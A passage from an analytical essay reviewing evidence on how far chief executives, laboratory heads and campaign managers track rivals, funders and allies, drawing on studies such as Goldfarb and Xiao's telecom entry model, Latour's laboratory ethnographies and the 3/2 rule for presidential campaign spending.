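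Only 2 percent said that competitors had little effect on each other. About 12 percent mentioned the difficulty of collecting information, and about 12 percent the difficulty of analyzing it. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that managers neglect reactions mainly because they expect to gain little from predicting them, and less because it costs too much. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, because the managers were explaining the whole ranking of factors, and an answer such as "internal factors are more important" hardly explains why those factors came first. Expected gains and costs are also hard to separate, since a prediction may be worth little because good information is hard to get.

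The managers may be right that they have little to gain from predicting competitors' reactions. Montgomery and colleagues cite other research in which the most common response to a competitor's move was no response. A manager who never thinks about reactions will therefore often do just as well as one who carefully works out, correctly, that there will be none. But Montgomery and colleagues also cite a simulation by Clark and Montgomery in which managers failed to notice 79 percent of competitors' reactions and performed worse as a result. Managers who miss that many reactions will naturally underestimate how much reactions matter.

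### Levels of reasoning about rivals

Economists use a "cognitive hierarchy" model to describe more precisely how far people think about each other. In this model, people at each level assume that everyone else reasons at a lower level. Camerer, Ho and Chong developed it from laboratory games and had people at the lowest level choose at random. For business decisions, Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, instead had the lowest-level manager assess a market sensibly but decide as if no rivals existed.

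In a simple example, four firms must decide at the same time whether to enter a new market. A firm that enters earns 100, less 45 for each rival that also enters, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. A single entrant would earn 100, two would earn 55 each, three would earn 10 each, and four would lose 35 each. A well-informed manager does best by entering only when no more than two rivals will.

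A level 0 manager ignores the rivals, expects to earn 100 and enters. A level 1 manager assumes all three rivals are level 0, so she expects them to enter. Their entry would cost her 135 and leave her with a loss of 35, so she stays out.

A level 2 manager thinks that her rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. The model sets the proportions with a Poisson distribution, which depends on a single number, the average level. Goldfarb and Xiao estimated an average of 2.59 for the managers they studied. If we use that average for every firm, the level 2 manager believes that each rival has a 28 percent chance of being level 0 and a 72 percent chance of being level 1. Only level 0 rivals enter, so she expects an average of 0.84 entrants among her three rivals. Her expected profit is 100 minus 45 times 0.84, or about 62, so she enters.

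| Level | What the manager believes about each rival | Rivals expected to enter | Expected profit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores them | 0 | 100 | Enter |
| 1 | Certainly level 0 | 3 | −35 | Stay out |
| 2 | 28% level 0, 72% level 1 | 0.84 | 62 | Enter |
| 3 | 14% level 0, 37% level 1, 48% level 2 | 1.88 | 15 | Enter |

Managers at levels 0, 2 and 3 all enter, so we cannot work out a manager's level from one decision. Among these managers, those at higher levels forecast the earnings from entering more accurately. If rivals had the estimated mixture of levels, entering would earn about 1 on average. The level 0 manager's forecast is off by 99, the level 2 manager's by about 61 and the level 3 manager's by about 14.

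More reasoning does not guarantee a better result in any particular case. If all four managers are level 2, each expects fewer than one rival, so all four enter and lose money. If all four are level 1, nobody enters a market that would have supported three firms. Managers in this model always underestimate how clever their rivals are, and higher-level managers have an advantage because they underestimate by less.

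### Which telephone companies entered which cities

Goldfarb and Xiao applied this model to American telephone companies. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition, and new companies had to choose which cities to enter. Many chose the same cities and suffered large losses. Goldfarb and Xiao examined 96 companies and 234 midsize cities in 1998. On average, about 25 of the companies had a license to enter each city, but only two had entered.

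They found that companies tended to choose cities with fewer competitors if their chief executive had more experience, had a degree in economics or business, or had attended a highly selective university. They then estimated each company's level, meaning how many steps ahead it seemed to think, from its own characteristics and its chief executive's. In their model, an average level of 2.59 implies that 7.5 percent of decisions came from level 0, 19 percent from level 1, and the rest from higher levels.

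Those percentages are calculated from the average and the Poisson formula, not observed, and in the model, the same company can reason at different levels in different cities. So they don't show that 7.5 percent of chief executives never thought about the competition.

The estimated differences also do not hold for all managers. Among managers with little experience, those with a degree in economics or business had an estimated level about 40 percent higher than those without one. Among managers without such a degree, those with five years' experience had an estimated level about 26 percent higher than those with one year. But most managers had the degree, and among them the estimated level hardly varied with experience.

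Companies with higher estimated levels were more likely to survive until 2002, after a crash in telecommunications stocks had put many out of business. This is the most direct evidence here that anticipating rivals helps a company and not only its managers, but it is not very strong. The link with survival was significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the usual standard, and estimated ability explained about 5 percent of the variation in survival. Among survivors, companies with higher levels also had more revenue, but that link was no longer statistically significant once Goldfarb and Xiao accounted for company age and number of employees.

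A deeper difficulty is that the estimated level is calculated from characteristics such as the chief executive's education and experience and the company's age and ownership. The level may therefore predict survival because these characteristics help a company in ways that have nothing to do with rivals. For example, an experienced chief executive may hire better engineers. Goldfarb and Xiao assume that education and experience matter mainly by improving the ability to anticipate rivals. In support, they show that among companies that entered a city, those with better-educated and more experienced chief executives were no more likely to survive. They acknowledge that this does not prove the assumption.

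Goldfarb and Xiao also acknowledge that well-connected managers may have had inside information about rivals' plans, and that the chief executive's background may reflect the quality of the whole staff. A company would get the same estimated level if an analyst, rather than the chief executive, worked out which cities would be crowded. Motives can also distort the estimates. Companies owned by larger telecommunications firms had lower estimated levels, and Goldfarb and Xiao suspect that their managers were rewarded for growing fast and could rely on the parent company to cover their losses. Such managers might enter a city even if they correctly predicted that it would be crowded.

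By 2002 the estimated average level had risen to 4.35. Goldfarb and Xiao do not determine whether it rose because weaker companies closed or because the survivors learned. They also warn that the 2002 figure means something different, because by then companies could see where their rivals had gone, so managers did not need to predict which cities would be full.

This study is compatible with the low figures that Montgomery and colleagues found. The telephone companies chose cities at roughly the same time, so a good manager needed to predict what rivals would do, not how they would react. More managers in the earlier studies mentioned rivals' future actions than their reactions, though those who did were still a minority. Also, Montgomery and colleagues recorded what managers brought up, while Goldfarb and Xiao drew inferences from what companies did. A manager who has learned from experience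 to avoid popular cities may make the same choices as one who calculates rivals' moves.

### Which meaning of "requires" the results support

The weakest claim, that executives normally model power, is better supported for people inside the organization than for rivals. The vice presidents in the computer firms, whether or not they lobbied, could explain who made decisions and what might change that person's mind. Chief executives adjusted their behavior when their boards became more independent. Most managers keep track of what rivals have done, but predicting how rivals will react does not seem to be a normal part of the job.

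That makes it hard to maintain that open-ended business decisions strictly require strategic competitive reasoning. Managers at leading companies set prices and launched products, apparently without it. For some of these decisions, the managers may have considered rivals' reactions without mentioning them, or a specialist elsewhere in the company may have considered them. But the experienced managers in the third study found the results believable, and many said that companies give their people little reason to predict how rivals will react.

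There is no comparable evidence against the strict claim about internal politics. Every executive these researchers studied had at least a rough idea of who controlled what, so their work does not show whether an executive without one would succeed or fail.

The modest claim that people do the job better when they model power has the best support, but each study behind it has a different weakness. Krackhardt measured accuracy well but compared it with reputation rather than job performance. Burt and Ronchi found large benefits, but these were to careers, and people were not assigned at random. Goldfarb and Xiao looked at whether companies survived, but had to infer how their managers reasoned. I think it is more likely than not that a better understanding of colleagues and rivals gives executives a real advantage. I am much less certain how much the company benefits, since an executive can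 use the same understanding to win a promotion or protect a salary.

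## What principal investigators must track to keep a laboratory running

Principal investigators do much of what chief executives do, on a smaller scale and with less preparation. In *Learning How to Run a Lab*, Alexandrov and Bourne (2013) compare a laboratory's size and staff turnover to those of a small company, and find it surprising that the scientists in charge don't normally have formal management training. Universities hire principal investigators mainly for their research, so if they know a lot about money and influence, they are less likely than executives to have been chosen for their political talent. They may have learned about money and influence on the job, or those who never learned may have lost their laboratories.

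### Where the time goes

In 2012 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an alliance of US government agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 13,453 of them, a response rate of 26 percent. On average, respondents estimated that meeting requirements took 42 percent of their research time on these projects, and active research took the rest. Proposals took 15.4 percent of the total, administration before the award 5.7 percent, administration after it 13.6 percent, and reports 7.6 percent.

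The partnership's first survey, in 2005, also found 42 percent. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports 6,081 replies to 23,325 invitations, also about a quarter. People who resent paperwork have the most reason to answer a survey about it, and the same kind of person may have replied both times, so the agreement between the two surveys doesn't correct for this bias.

Much of this work calls for little knowledge of power. The most common administrative tasks concerned project finances, personnel and records of how staff divided their time, and an investigator can do all of them correctly by following instructions. Proposals are different because the writer has to persuade people who can refuse. Respondents estimated that adequate administrative help would cut the 42 percent to about 31, which would leave them with nearly three quarters of the work. That may be because funders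 want to deal with the scientist in charge, or because nobody else knows the science well enough to write about it.

### What exemplary investigators said

Like O*NET's ratings, a survey of working hours reveals little about what people understand. Antes, Kuykendall and DuBois (2019), in *The lab management practices of “Research Exemplars” that foster research rigor*, learned more by asking outstanding investigators how they ran their groups. They asked nearly 1,500 deans, department chairs and research administrators to nominate federally funded scientists who did important work and had a reputation for professionalism and integrity. They received 81 nominations, checked them with the scientists' colleagues and a panel of researchers, and interviewed 52 people by telephone for about an hour each.

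On average, these 52 researchers had published 138 papers, brought in about $27 million in grants over their careers, and led a group of 12. Those who needed outside grants submitted an average of 5.4 proposals a year. At least half of the 52 mentioned each of these eight practices: holding regular team meetings (83 percent), sharing ownership of decisions (73), supervising people closely (71), training them properly (67), encouraging positive attitudes toward research regulations (65), scrutinizing data (61), stating values and expectations (60), and following written procedures (50).

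None of the eight is about winning grants, handling the dean or watching competitors. But the interviewers asked mainly about rigor, regulations and relationships within the team, and told people to concentrate on their own laboratories, so we can't conclude that the investigators ignored everyone outside the laboratory.

Some of the investigators understood that their power could cut them off from information they needed. A junior researcher who depends on the boss's approval has a reason to hide a failed experiment. One interviewee said that researchers go into "safe mode" when someone yells at them and stop really being scientists. Another told the team that the only mistake nobody can fix is one they don't report. These investigators ran their meetings so that it was safer to bring bad news.

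Other investigators thought in a similar way about people who had power over them. One recommended getting to know the members of the institutional review board, the committee that decides whether research on human subjects may go ahead. This investigator invited them to the laboratory and asked for their views on difficult decisions. The investigator did this to follow the rules, but it is also a good way to win the trust of people who can stop a study.

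The sample can't show whether this kind of understanding made the investigators successful. Administrators, deans and department chairs made up 80 percent of the nominators, and reviewers could treat large grants as a sign of good research. An excellent scientist who often fought with the dean would have had trouble getting into the sample. Antes and colleagues also had no comparison group of less successful investigators.

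### The cycle of credibility

A laboratory that depends on grants survives only if this year's results help it win funding for next year's work. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) explain how this works, drawing on Latour's two years of observing hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in California. They argue that scientists mainly pursue credibility, the ability to go on doing science because other people trust their work. They distinguish this from reward, such as a prize for past work.

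The cycle starts with money, which a group spends on staff and equipment. The staff use the equipment to produce data, turn the data into an argument, and publish it in an article. If other scientists find that they can rely on the article, the group gains credibility, which helps it win the next grant. Each step depends on the one before, so a failure at any step puts the rest at risk. One researcher said that a colleague named Ray would lose his job if he could not get a test for a particular substance to work. Without the test, the group would have no data, and the money and time already spent would not lead to a paper.

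The group's work on the hormone somatostatin shows why other scientists' needs matter. Diabetes researchers could not separate the effects of insulin from those of another hormone, glucagon. Somatostatin, which came from an unrelated field, turned out to suppress glucagon. Clinicians wanted it because they could run better experiments with it, and Latour and Woolgar think that any wish to honor its discoverers mattered much less. The group gained credibility because it had something others could use.

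Scientists need money, data, articles and other people's trust to continue their work, whether they hope to relieve suffering or to get tenure. All four are forms of power in Carlsmith's sense, so scientists with very different motives have reason to plan around power.

A biochemist whom Latour and Woolgar call Sparrow apparently misjudged where his credibility came from. His first paper from the laboratory, on making a substance that triggers the release of a hormone, received hundreds of citations. He later switched to another problem so that he could work on his own. According to Latour and Woolgar, he didn't realize that he owed most of his standing to the laboratory's resources and to the demand for that one substance. He ended up without space or grant money, and the institute dismissed him. But his next seven papers had received no more than ten citations each, so the institute may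 also have lost confidence in his science.

The head of the group, whom they call C, understood the cycle much better. They describe him as a full-time investor who left the experiments to others and made sure the group worked on promising problems and received money and recognition. In 1975, when he was supposed to be handing over to younger colleagues, he went back to doing experiments himself. In a little over three months he worked out the structure of an opiate-like substance, a problem competitors had spent several years on. Within six months he was the most sought-after member of the group. He had chosen the problem shrewdly, but he also knew the chemistry and had a very well-equipped laboratory.

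Even so, C lost his staff when a senior colleague won enough support from the same institution to equip a similar laboratory and took most of C's technicians with him. C still had equipment and a little money, and he was confident he could start again with younger researchers. His discovery made him famous in a new field, but it also helped break up the arrangement under which the group had worked.

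Latour and Woolgar give good reasons to think that scientists in a laboratory like the one they observed have to know who needs their results and who will pay for the next ones. Their evidence does not support their stronger conclusion, "The better politicians and strategists they are, the better the science they produce." They observed only one laboratory, and they judged success largely by citations, positions and resources, all of which a good politician might obtain without doing better science.

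### The boss who travels and the collaborator who doesn't

Running this cycle can take up all of a laboratory head's time. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) tells the story of "the boss", the head of a California laboratory, through an observer's log of about a week in March. The boss wants scientists to accept a brain substance that Latour calls pandorin. He flies to Scotland to see a colleague who doubts that it is real, discusses patents and clinical trials with a French drug company, and talks to the French health ministry about a new laboratory. In Washington he asks the president for more research money. Over lunch at the National Academy of Sciences, he argues for a new section for his field and discusses how to vote down another scientist.

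He can be careful as well as pushy. When visitors come to assess his application for a million-dollar grant, he stays in his office so as not to influence them. He also tours a slaughterhouse to persuade the workers to behead sheep in a way that does less damage to the part of the brain he needs. Almost everyone he talks to controls something the laboratory lacks.

Meanwhile, one of his collaborators spends twelve hours a day on experiments. She is slightly condescending about his travels, wants to keep her distance from lawyers, industry and government, and says, "I am just doing science." Latour compares their activities over a year and finds that she has benefited from nearly everything she avoided.

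| What the boss did | What the collaborator gained |
|---|---|
| Pressed the journal *Endocrinology* to take his field more seriously | A paper in a new section of the journal |
| Spoke about diabetes research at the White House | A technician, paid for by a diabetes association |
| Argued with the slaughterhouse workers | Cleaner brain tissue |
| Taught a university course | Two graduate students |
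| Helped to set up an instrument company | A new instrument for mapping tiny amounts of brain chemicals |
| Negotiated with French officials | The offer of a laboratory in France |

Latour argues that a bench scientist can spend all her time on science only because the head of her laboratory does everything else. As her experiments become purer and more expensive, he has to persuade more people to support them. He depends on her too, since he can't keep his promises to those supporters if her results don't hold up. An AI system that did only the bench work would likewise need someone to run the laboratory.

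The collaborator does excellent technical work without planning around power. We can't tell from her remark about just doing science whether she knows how the boss gets his results. Either way, she isn't running a laboratory, so she doesn't count against the claim that running one requires modeling power. If she accepted the French offer, she would have to take over at least some of the boss's work or find someone else to do it.

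The story is more useful for explaining how the boss's efforts helped her than for measuring how much they helped. Latour connects each of her gains neatly to one of those efforts, and he doesn't examine a similar laboratory whose head didn't travel. He contrasts her with João, an engineer in São Paulo who designed computer chips. João and his boss thought that whoever controlled the chips would rule the computer industry, and they expected their workshop to become the center of a national effort. But the government limited only computer imports and still allowed imports of chips, which were cheaper and better than theirs.

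João lost his potential industrial partners, failed to get a grant for new equipment, and ended up with no colleagues in Brazil who could criticize his designs. Latour concludes that a specialist without support soon stops being a specialist. João and his boss were interested in power and had a theory about who would need them, but the theory was wrong. A better one might not have helped much against stronger Japanese competitors and 300 percent inflation.

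### Racing other laboratories

Scientists also have to decide how closely to watch their rivals. Latour quotes a passage from James Watson's memoir in which Watson and Francis Crick read a paper by the chemist Linus Pauling on the structure of DNA before its publication and noticed a basic chemical mistake. They expected the paper to circulate by mid-March and other chemists to spot the error within days, so they estimated that they had up to six weeks before Pauling returned to the problem at full speed. They also hoped that his reputation would discourage colleagues from checking the details.

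This is a detailed forecast of what a rival would do, but it isn't strategic competitive reasoning in Montgomery and colleagues' sense, because Watson and Crick weren't predicting how Pauling would react to a move of their own. It is also a winner's recollection of one of the most famous races in science.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied such races on a much larger scale in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023). They chose structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, because its researchers record their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. They used the archive to identify teams racing each other and to see what happened to the losers. Teams that lost were 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Winners received more attention, but the races were far from winner-take-all. The total damage from losing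 may be greater, because a team that gave up before recording anything would be missing from the archive.

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examine how competition affects the work itself. They start with a model in which scientists choose whether to take on a project and how long to spend on it. Spending longer improves the quality of the work but gives rivals more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most scientists, so the people working on them have the strongest reason to hurry.

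Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paper is worth 70 to a scientist if she publishes now and 100 if she works on it for six more months, but only 40 if a rival publishes during those months. With one rival who has a 30 percent chance of finishing in that time, waiting is worth an average of 82, so she should wait. With three such rivals working independently, the chance that at least one finishes rises to about 66 percent. Waiting is then worth an average of about 61, so she should publish now.

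Her decision also depends on how bad she thinks it is to lose. If a paper that comes second is worth 80 instead of 40, waiting is worth about 87 even with three rivals. A scientist who overestimates the penalty will therefore hurry when she should wait. Losing has a fairly modest effect on publication, which suggests that this is a real danger.

The Protein Data Bank includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which allowed Hill and Stein to test the model. Structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in 1971.

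These results suggest that structural biologists respond to competition but need only a rough idea of it. To behave as the model predicts, a scientist has to know that a protein is important and that other groups are probably working on it, but not which groups they are, who funds them, or what they would do if she changed her plans. An investigator who tells everyone to hurry whenever a topic is fashionable would produce the same pattern.

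### Good science and continued funding

In structural biology, then, trying to beat rivals can make the science worse. In *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), astronomers say that competition for credit can lead them to publish too early, split their findings into many small papers and withhold information. But they say it also gives competing groups an incentive to check each other's results, which makes the results more reliable.

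Scientists need some understanding of other people just to do good work. In *Laboratory Life*, a researcher told a younger colleague that some measurements were too noisy to convince anybody, or at least anybody good. Latour and Woolgar suspect that a scientist privately argues with the whole field and tries to anticipate every objection. Doing this well requires knowing how colleagues judge evidence, but not who controls their budgets.

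Applying for grants requires a different kind of prediction, about what a panel will fund. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) treats this as a contest in which applicants benefit substantially only if they win. When good proposals outnumber grants, competition stiffens and applicants gain much less for the effort they put into each proposal. Such a contest rewards skill at describing future science. Prizes would instead reward finished work, and a lottery would give applicants less reason to perfect their proposals.

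Good research requires equipment, but the need to persuade a panel to pay for it comes from how funding agencies distribute money. Funders could therefore reduce the persuasion scientists have to do without reducing the amount of science they do. Persuasion and research are still hard to separate in practice, because a convincing result is one of the best arguments for a grant, and scientists need equipment to get such a result.

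### What secure funding changes

The US National Institutes of Health run their own laboratories, whose researchers don't apply for outside grants. Antes and colleagues interviewed 52 investigators, four of whom worked there. Their colleagues and the reviewers judged these four outstanding, along with people who wrote several proposals a year, so leading excellent research doesn't strictly require winning grants. Hill and Stein's results suggest that a different kind of job can also reduce the pressure to race.

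Neither kind of security ends organizational politics. When C's group at the Salk Institute broke up, its members were really fighting over space, equipment and research programs, even though they often argued about credit. A guaranteed budget would not have settled who got the rooms. Watson and Crick's boss had told them to stop working on DNA, and they had trouble getting X-ray pictures from Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin in London. More money would not have guaranteed them permission or other people's data.

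An investigator with secure funding can probably manage with a much simpler model of power, limited to the director, a few committees and nearby colleagues. Some may do well with almost no model if the director likes their work and deals with everyone else. But the director then has to convince a government or a donor, on behalf of every laboratory in the institute, that the institute is worth funding.

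## What campaign managers must track, and how well they do it

Chief executives and principal investigators need influence over budgets, staff and equipment to make or discover something else, whereas a campaign manager's goal is power itself, as public office for their candidate. Of Carlsmith's three examples, winning an election should therefore support his claim most easily, because a manager with no idea how candidates gain office could hardly begin. It is less obvious how much more the manager has to know, and how accurately.

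Predictions are easier to test in elections than in companies or laboratories, because every election ends in a vote count that researchers can compare with what the campaign's staff predicted. A company rarely records which directors its chief executive expected to oppose a plan.

### What a training manual tells managers to do

The National Democratic Institute's *Political Campaign Planning Manual* (2009) describes the job in detail for candidates in Malaysia. The institute (NDI) is a nonprofit that works with politicians in many countries, and its staff in Russia wrote the first version about ten years earlier. The manual compares the candidate to the heart of the campaign and the manager to the brain. Once the two have agreed on a strategy, it advises the candidate to meet voters and donors and leave the rest to the manager.

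The work begins with research, much of it about power. NDI tells the team to find out who the district's political players are, which civic and business leaders could influence the race, who controls the local media, and how the opponents will pay for their campaigns. The team should also look for anything it could exploit in an opponent's past, and examine its own candidate as an opponent would.

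Next, the team works out how many votes it needs. In NDI's example, a district has 50,000 voters and a turnout of 75 percent, so 37,500 people vote and 18,751 votes guarantee victory. If the campaign can persuade seven of every ten people it talks to, it has to talk to about 26,800 people. With a third serious candidate, fewer votes might be enough, so even this simple calculation depends on how many rivals the candidate has and how they divide the vote.

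The team then chooses which voters to pursue. NDI recommends focusing on places where people have switched parties between elections, or voted for different parties on the same day, because these voters seem the easiest to persuade. Contacting an opponent's supporters can backfire by reminding them to vote.

To prepare for attacks, NDI recommends an exercise by the American strategist Paul Tully. The team draws four boxes and fills them with what the campaign says about itself, what it says about its opponents, what they say about it, and what they say about themselves. The team also considers what each statement implies. For example, a candidate who claims to be the most experienced implies that the others are inexperienced, and should expect them to respond. This exercise is close to the strategic competitive reasoning that few business managers mentioned to Montgomery and colleagues. However,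 a team can fill in all four boxes without predicting which attack an opponent will choose.

Managers also need allies and money. A candidate who relies on a civic group's promise of 100,000 signatures but gets only 50,000 may fail to qualify for the ballot. NDI therefore advises campaigns to ask for specific help and check that it arrives. The group will expect something in return. NDI sorts donors by motive. Some know the candidate, some expect to gain money or influence from a victory, some share the candidate's views, and some just want an opponent to lose.

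A manager who followed all this advice would keep track of resources, alliances and rivals. But the manual only describes what trainers think managers should do. NDI complains that campaigns often forget to calculate how many votes they need, try to appeal to everybody, and don't write down their strategy, so the candidate and the manager may have different ones in mind. Some campaigns that make these mistakes presumably still win, since every election has a winner.

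### Campaign managers in official job lists

Official lists of occupations provide much less detail. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* shows "campaign manager" as another title for public relations managers, and O*NET also lists it under public relations specialists. The title may well refer to people who run advertising campaigns. The tasks in O*NET's *Public Relations Managers* include drafting speeches for company executives, managing communications budgets and maintaining company archives, but none mentions elections, votes or opponents.

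The European Commission's classification of occupations has a closer match, the "election agent". According to the copy in World Of Taxonomy's *election agent*, election agents manage a candidate's campaign, develop strategies to persuade the public, and research which image and ideas would win the most votes. They also oversee elections to make sure they are accurate, which is strange because most people would want someone neutral to do that. In *Profession election agent*, a version of the entry on the careers website 123test, monitoring political campaigns means checking that they follow the regulations, not watching what the other side is doing.

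The Commission has a separate entry for people who advise the candidate and campaign managers. World Of Taxonomy's *political campaign officer* describes them as helping with strategy, staff coordination, advertising and research. Neither Commission description mentions donors, allies or rival candidates.

A job description can leave out rivals even when the whole point of the job is to beat them. Campaign managers obviously pay attention to their opponents, even if a description of their work doesn't say so. O*NET's list of tasks for chief executives doesn't mention competitors either, and we shouldn't conclude from this that chief executives ignore them.

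### The 3/2 rule

One part of a campaign manager's job, dividing resources among places, is simple enough to analyze mathematically. In almost every US state, the presidential candidate with the most votes receives all the state's electoral votes, and the candidate with a majority of electoral votes nationwide becomes president. *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974) treats the contest as a zero-sum game between two candidates, in which one's gain is the other's loss. It finds that candidates should spend roughly in proportion to each state's electoral votes raised to the power of 3/2.

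Under the 3/2 rule, a state with 40 electoral votes should get eight times as much money as a state with 10, because it has four times as many votes and four to the power of 3/2 is eight. If a country had one state with 40 electoral votes and four with 10 each, a candidate with $12 million would spend $8 million in the large state and $1 million in each small one. Spending in proportion to electoral votes would change those amounts to $6 million and $1.5 million.

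The rule follows from a few assumptions:

- The two candidates have equal budgets, and each tries to win as many electoral votes as possible on average.
- Committed voters split evenly, so the uncommitted ones decide each state, and their number is proportional to the state's electoral votes.
- Uncommitted voters decide independently of each other. The chance that one of them picks a particular candidate equals that candidate's share of the spending in the state.

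If both candidates spend the same amount in a state, each has a 50 percent chance of winning any given uncommitted voter. The table shows what happens if one candidate spends slightly more and raises their chance to 50.1 percent. The numbers of voters and dollars are invented.

| | Small state | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral votes | 10 | 40 |
| Uncommitted voters | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Each candidate's spending at first | $1 million | $8 million |
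| Extra spending needed | about $4,000 | about $32,000 |
| New chance of winning the state | 58% | 66% |
| Average gain in electoral votes | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Cost per electoral vote gained | about $5,000 | about $5,200 |

The small state costs less to influence because the candidates are spending less there, so a small amount changes their shares more. But the same small change in each voter's behavior is worth about eight times as much in a state four times as large. The large state has four times as many electoral votes, and the change improves the candidate's chance of winning the state by about twice as much. This second effect grows with the square root of the number of voters, because random differences between voters largely cancel out in a big group, leaving a small advantage more likely to decide the result.

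When both candidates spend eight times as much in the large state as in the small one, an extra dollar buys about the same in either state, so neither candidate gains by moving a small amount. If each spent only $4 million in the large state, an extra electoral vote there would cost about $2,600, and both would want to move money into that state. Brams and Davis concluded that this can make voters in the largest states as much as three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

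### Using the rule without understanding it

A manager can use the rule with only a list of electoral votes and a calculator, although deriving it requires thinking through how each candidate would respond to the other until neither wants to change. Anyone trying to infer the manager's reasoning from the spending, as Goldfarb and Xiao did with telephone companies, might conclude that the manager was thinking several steps ahead, when Brams and Davis had done that thinking. Many of the instructions in NDI's manual could work the same way, since a novice can follow them without knowing why they help.

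A novice using the rule will be in trouble if the rival does something it doesn't allow for. Suppose that in the five-state country, with the same numbers of uncommitted voters as in the table, the rival learns that the novice is using the rule. The rival then spends nothing in one small state and moves the $1 million saved there to the other four states, $250,000 to each. The rival now accounts for 56 percent of the spending in three small states and 51 percent in the large one. In this model, that makes the rival almost certain to win all four, and with them 70 of the country's 80 electoral votes.

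A manager who understood the derivation could see that it covers only small changes and would watch for a move like this, while one who had only memorized the formula would have no reason to. So a fixed rule can replace a model of the rival as long as the rival behaves as the rule's inventors assumed.

### Where presidential candidates spend their time

Politicians and campaign observers already thought that populous states had disproportionate influence, according to *Resource Allocation in Presidential Campaign*, an analysis of the 1976 campaign. In *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975) examined candidates' trips and estimates of the time they spent in each state. They concluded that much of the apparent support for the 3/2 rule arose because candidates prefer states where the race is close. Size and closeness are related,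 so candidates could spend extra time in large states without considering size. They still found some evidence that candidates also preferred large states for their size.

Brams and Davis replied that their model itself predicts closer results in large states, because the choices of many independent voters tend to even out. Their critics acknowledge in *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* that the data seem at first glance to fit this prediction. In the two competitive elections the critics studied, states with fewer than nine electoral votes were on average less evenly divided than larger ones.

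But candidates win by much larger margins than they would if voters' differences simply evened out. If a million uncommitted voters each tossed a coin, the typical margin among them would be about a tenth of a percentage point. In New York, Democrats won five presidential elections in a row by an average of 26 points, according to Scientific American's *The Funky Math of the Electoral College*. Voters in the same state have a lot in common and respond to many of the same events, so their differences don't cancel out as neatly as in the model. Without the square-root effect, the same calculation implies that candidates should divide their spending among equally close states in proportion to electoral votes.

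The statistician Andrew Gelman also rejects the claim of a large-state bias. He told Scientific American that small states are slightly overrepresented because each gets at least three electoral votes. He agrees, however, that the system leads candidates to concentrate on swing states. *Every Vote Equal*, which advocates a national popular vote, reports that almost all general-election campaign events take place in closely divided states.

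Later work has taken closeness into account from the start. In the model from *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, candidates do best by concentrating on states that are likely both to be very close and to decide the national result. The study uses opinion polls available in September to estimate which states these are, and its recommendations closely resemble what campaigns have done.

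Presidential campaigns therefore seem to know where their efforts matter. They can work this out without knowing much about their rivals, because state polls contain most of the necessary information. The campaign manager may not do this work, either. Wikipedia's *Campaign manager* describes managers of presidential campaigns as mostly carrying out strategies that outside consultants have set.

### How well campaigns judge their own chances

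Campaign workers do less well at predicting the results of their own races. In Good Authority's *campaigns are not good at estimating whether they will win*, the political scientist Ryan Enos describes how he and Eitan Hersh surveyed almost 4,000 people working on nearly 200 Democratic campaigns in 2012, from Barack Obama's down to local races. Respondents predicted the final vote in their own race, and Enos and Hersh could then check the predictions against the results, including those of 127 races for lower offices.

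Enos and Hersh found that campaign staff were typically overconfident about their chances. Nervous staff might instead see a close race where there was none, but optimism was much more common than fear. Campaigns for incumbents and for higher offices judged their chances more accurately.

Incumbents' staff may understand elections better, since they have usually won at least one. They may also just have more information, and races for higher office get more polls. Optimism may also reduce accuracy less among people working for a likely winner.

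The survey has some limits as evidence about managers. Most people who work on a campaign don't run it, and many may never see its polls. They may have joined because they believed in the candidate, and some may have felt predicting defeat would be disloyal, especially in a survey the party had helped organize.

Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign suggests that the problem can extend to senior staff. Enos and Hersh quote a senior adviser who said after the defeat that he didn't think "one person" had seen it coming. But according to Good Authority, the campaign's own polls had suggested that Romney would lose, while some of his staff took hope from the feeling at his rallies. The campaign had fairly accurate information, but at least some of its staff didn't believe it or use it.

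Before the 2016 election, Enos and Hersh observed that Donald Trump's campaign, like most campaigns, thought it would probably win. It did win, but losing campaigns usually expect to win too, so its correct prediction is weak evidence that Trump's staff understood the race well.

A campaign can target well even if it forecasts badly. A presidential campaign that overestimates its support by three points in every state will still rank the states in the right order, and those in the middle are the most likely to decide a close election. But overconfidence can lead to other mistakes. NDI advises candidates who are comfortably ahead to avoid mentioning their opponents, and those who are behind to consider attacking them. A campaign that follows this advice but wrongly thinks it is comfortably ahead will hold back when it should consider attacking.

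### Predicting which messages work

Even a campaign that knows exactly where it stands has to change voters' minds. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues found that people who work in politics were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public. This weakness matters more for the question of competence than a bad forecast of the final vote, because choosing a message is one of a campaign's main decisions.

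Managers can partly make up for this by testing messages instead of trusting instinct. NDI recommends polling to find out which messages work before spending money on them, and to test opponents' likely messages along with the best replies. A manager who does this needs to know that voters' reactions are hard to predict, but doesn't need to be good at predicting them. Testing is much harder in a small local race, where NDI warns that a poll could cost as much as the rest of the campaign. Managers of small campaigns therefore have to rely most on their own judgment, with the least help in correcting it.

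### Winning with an inaccurate model

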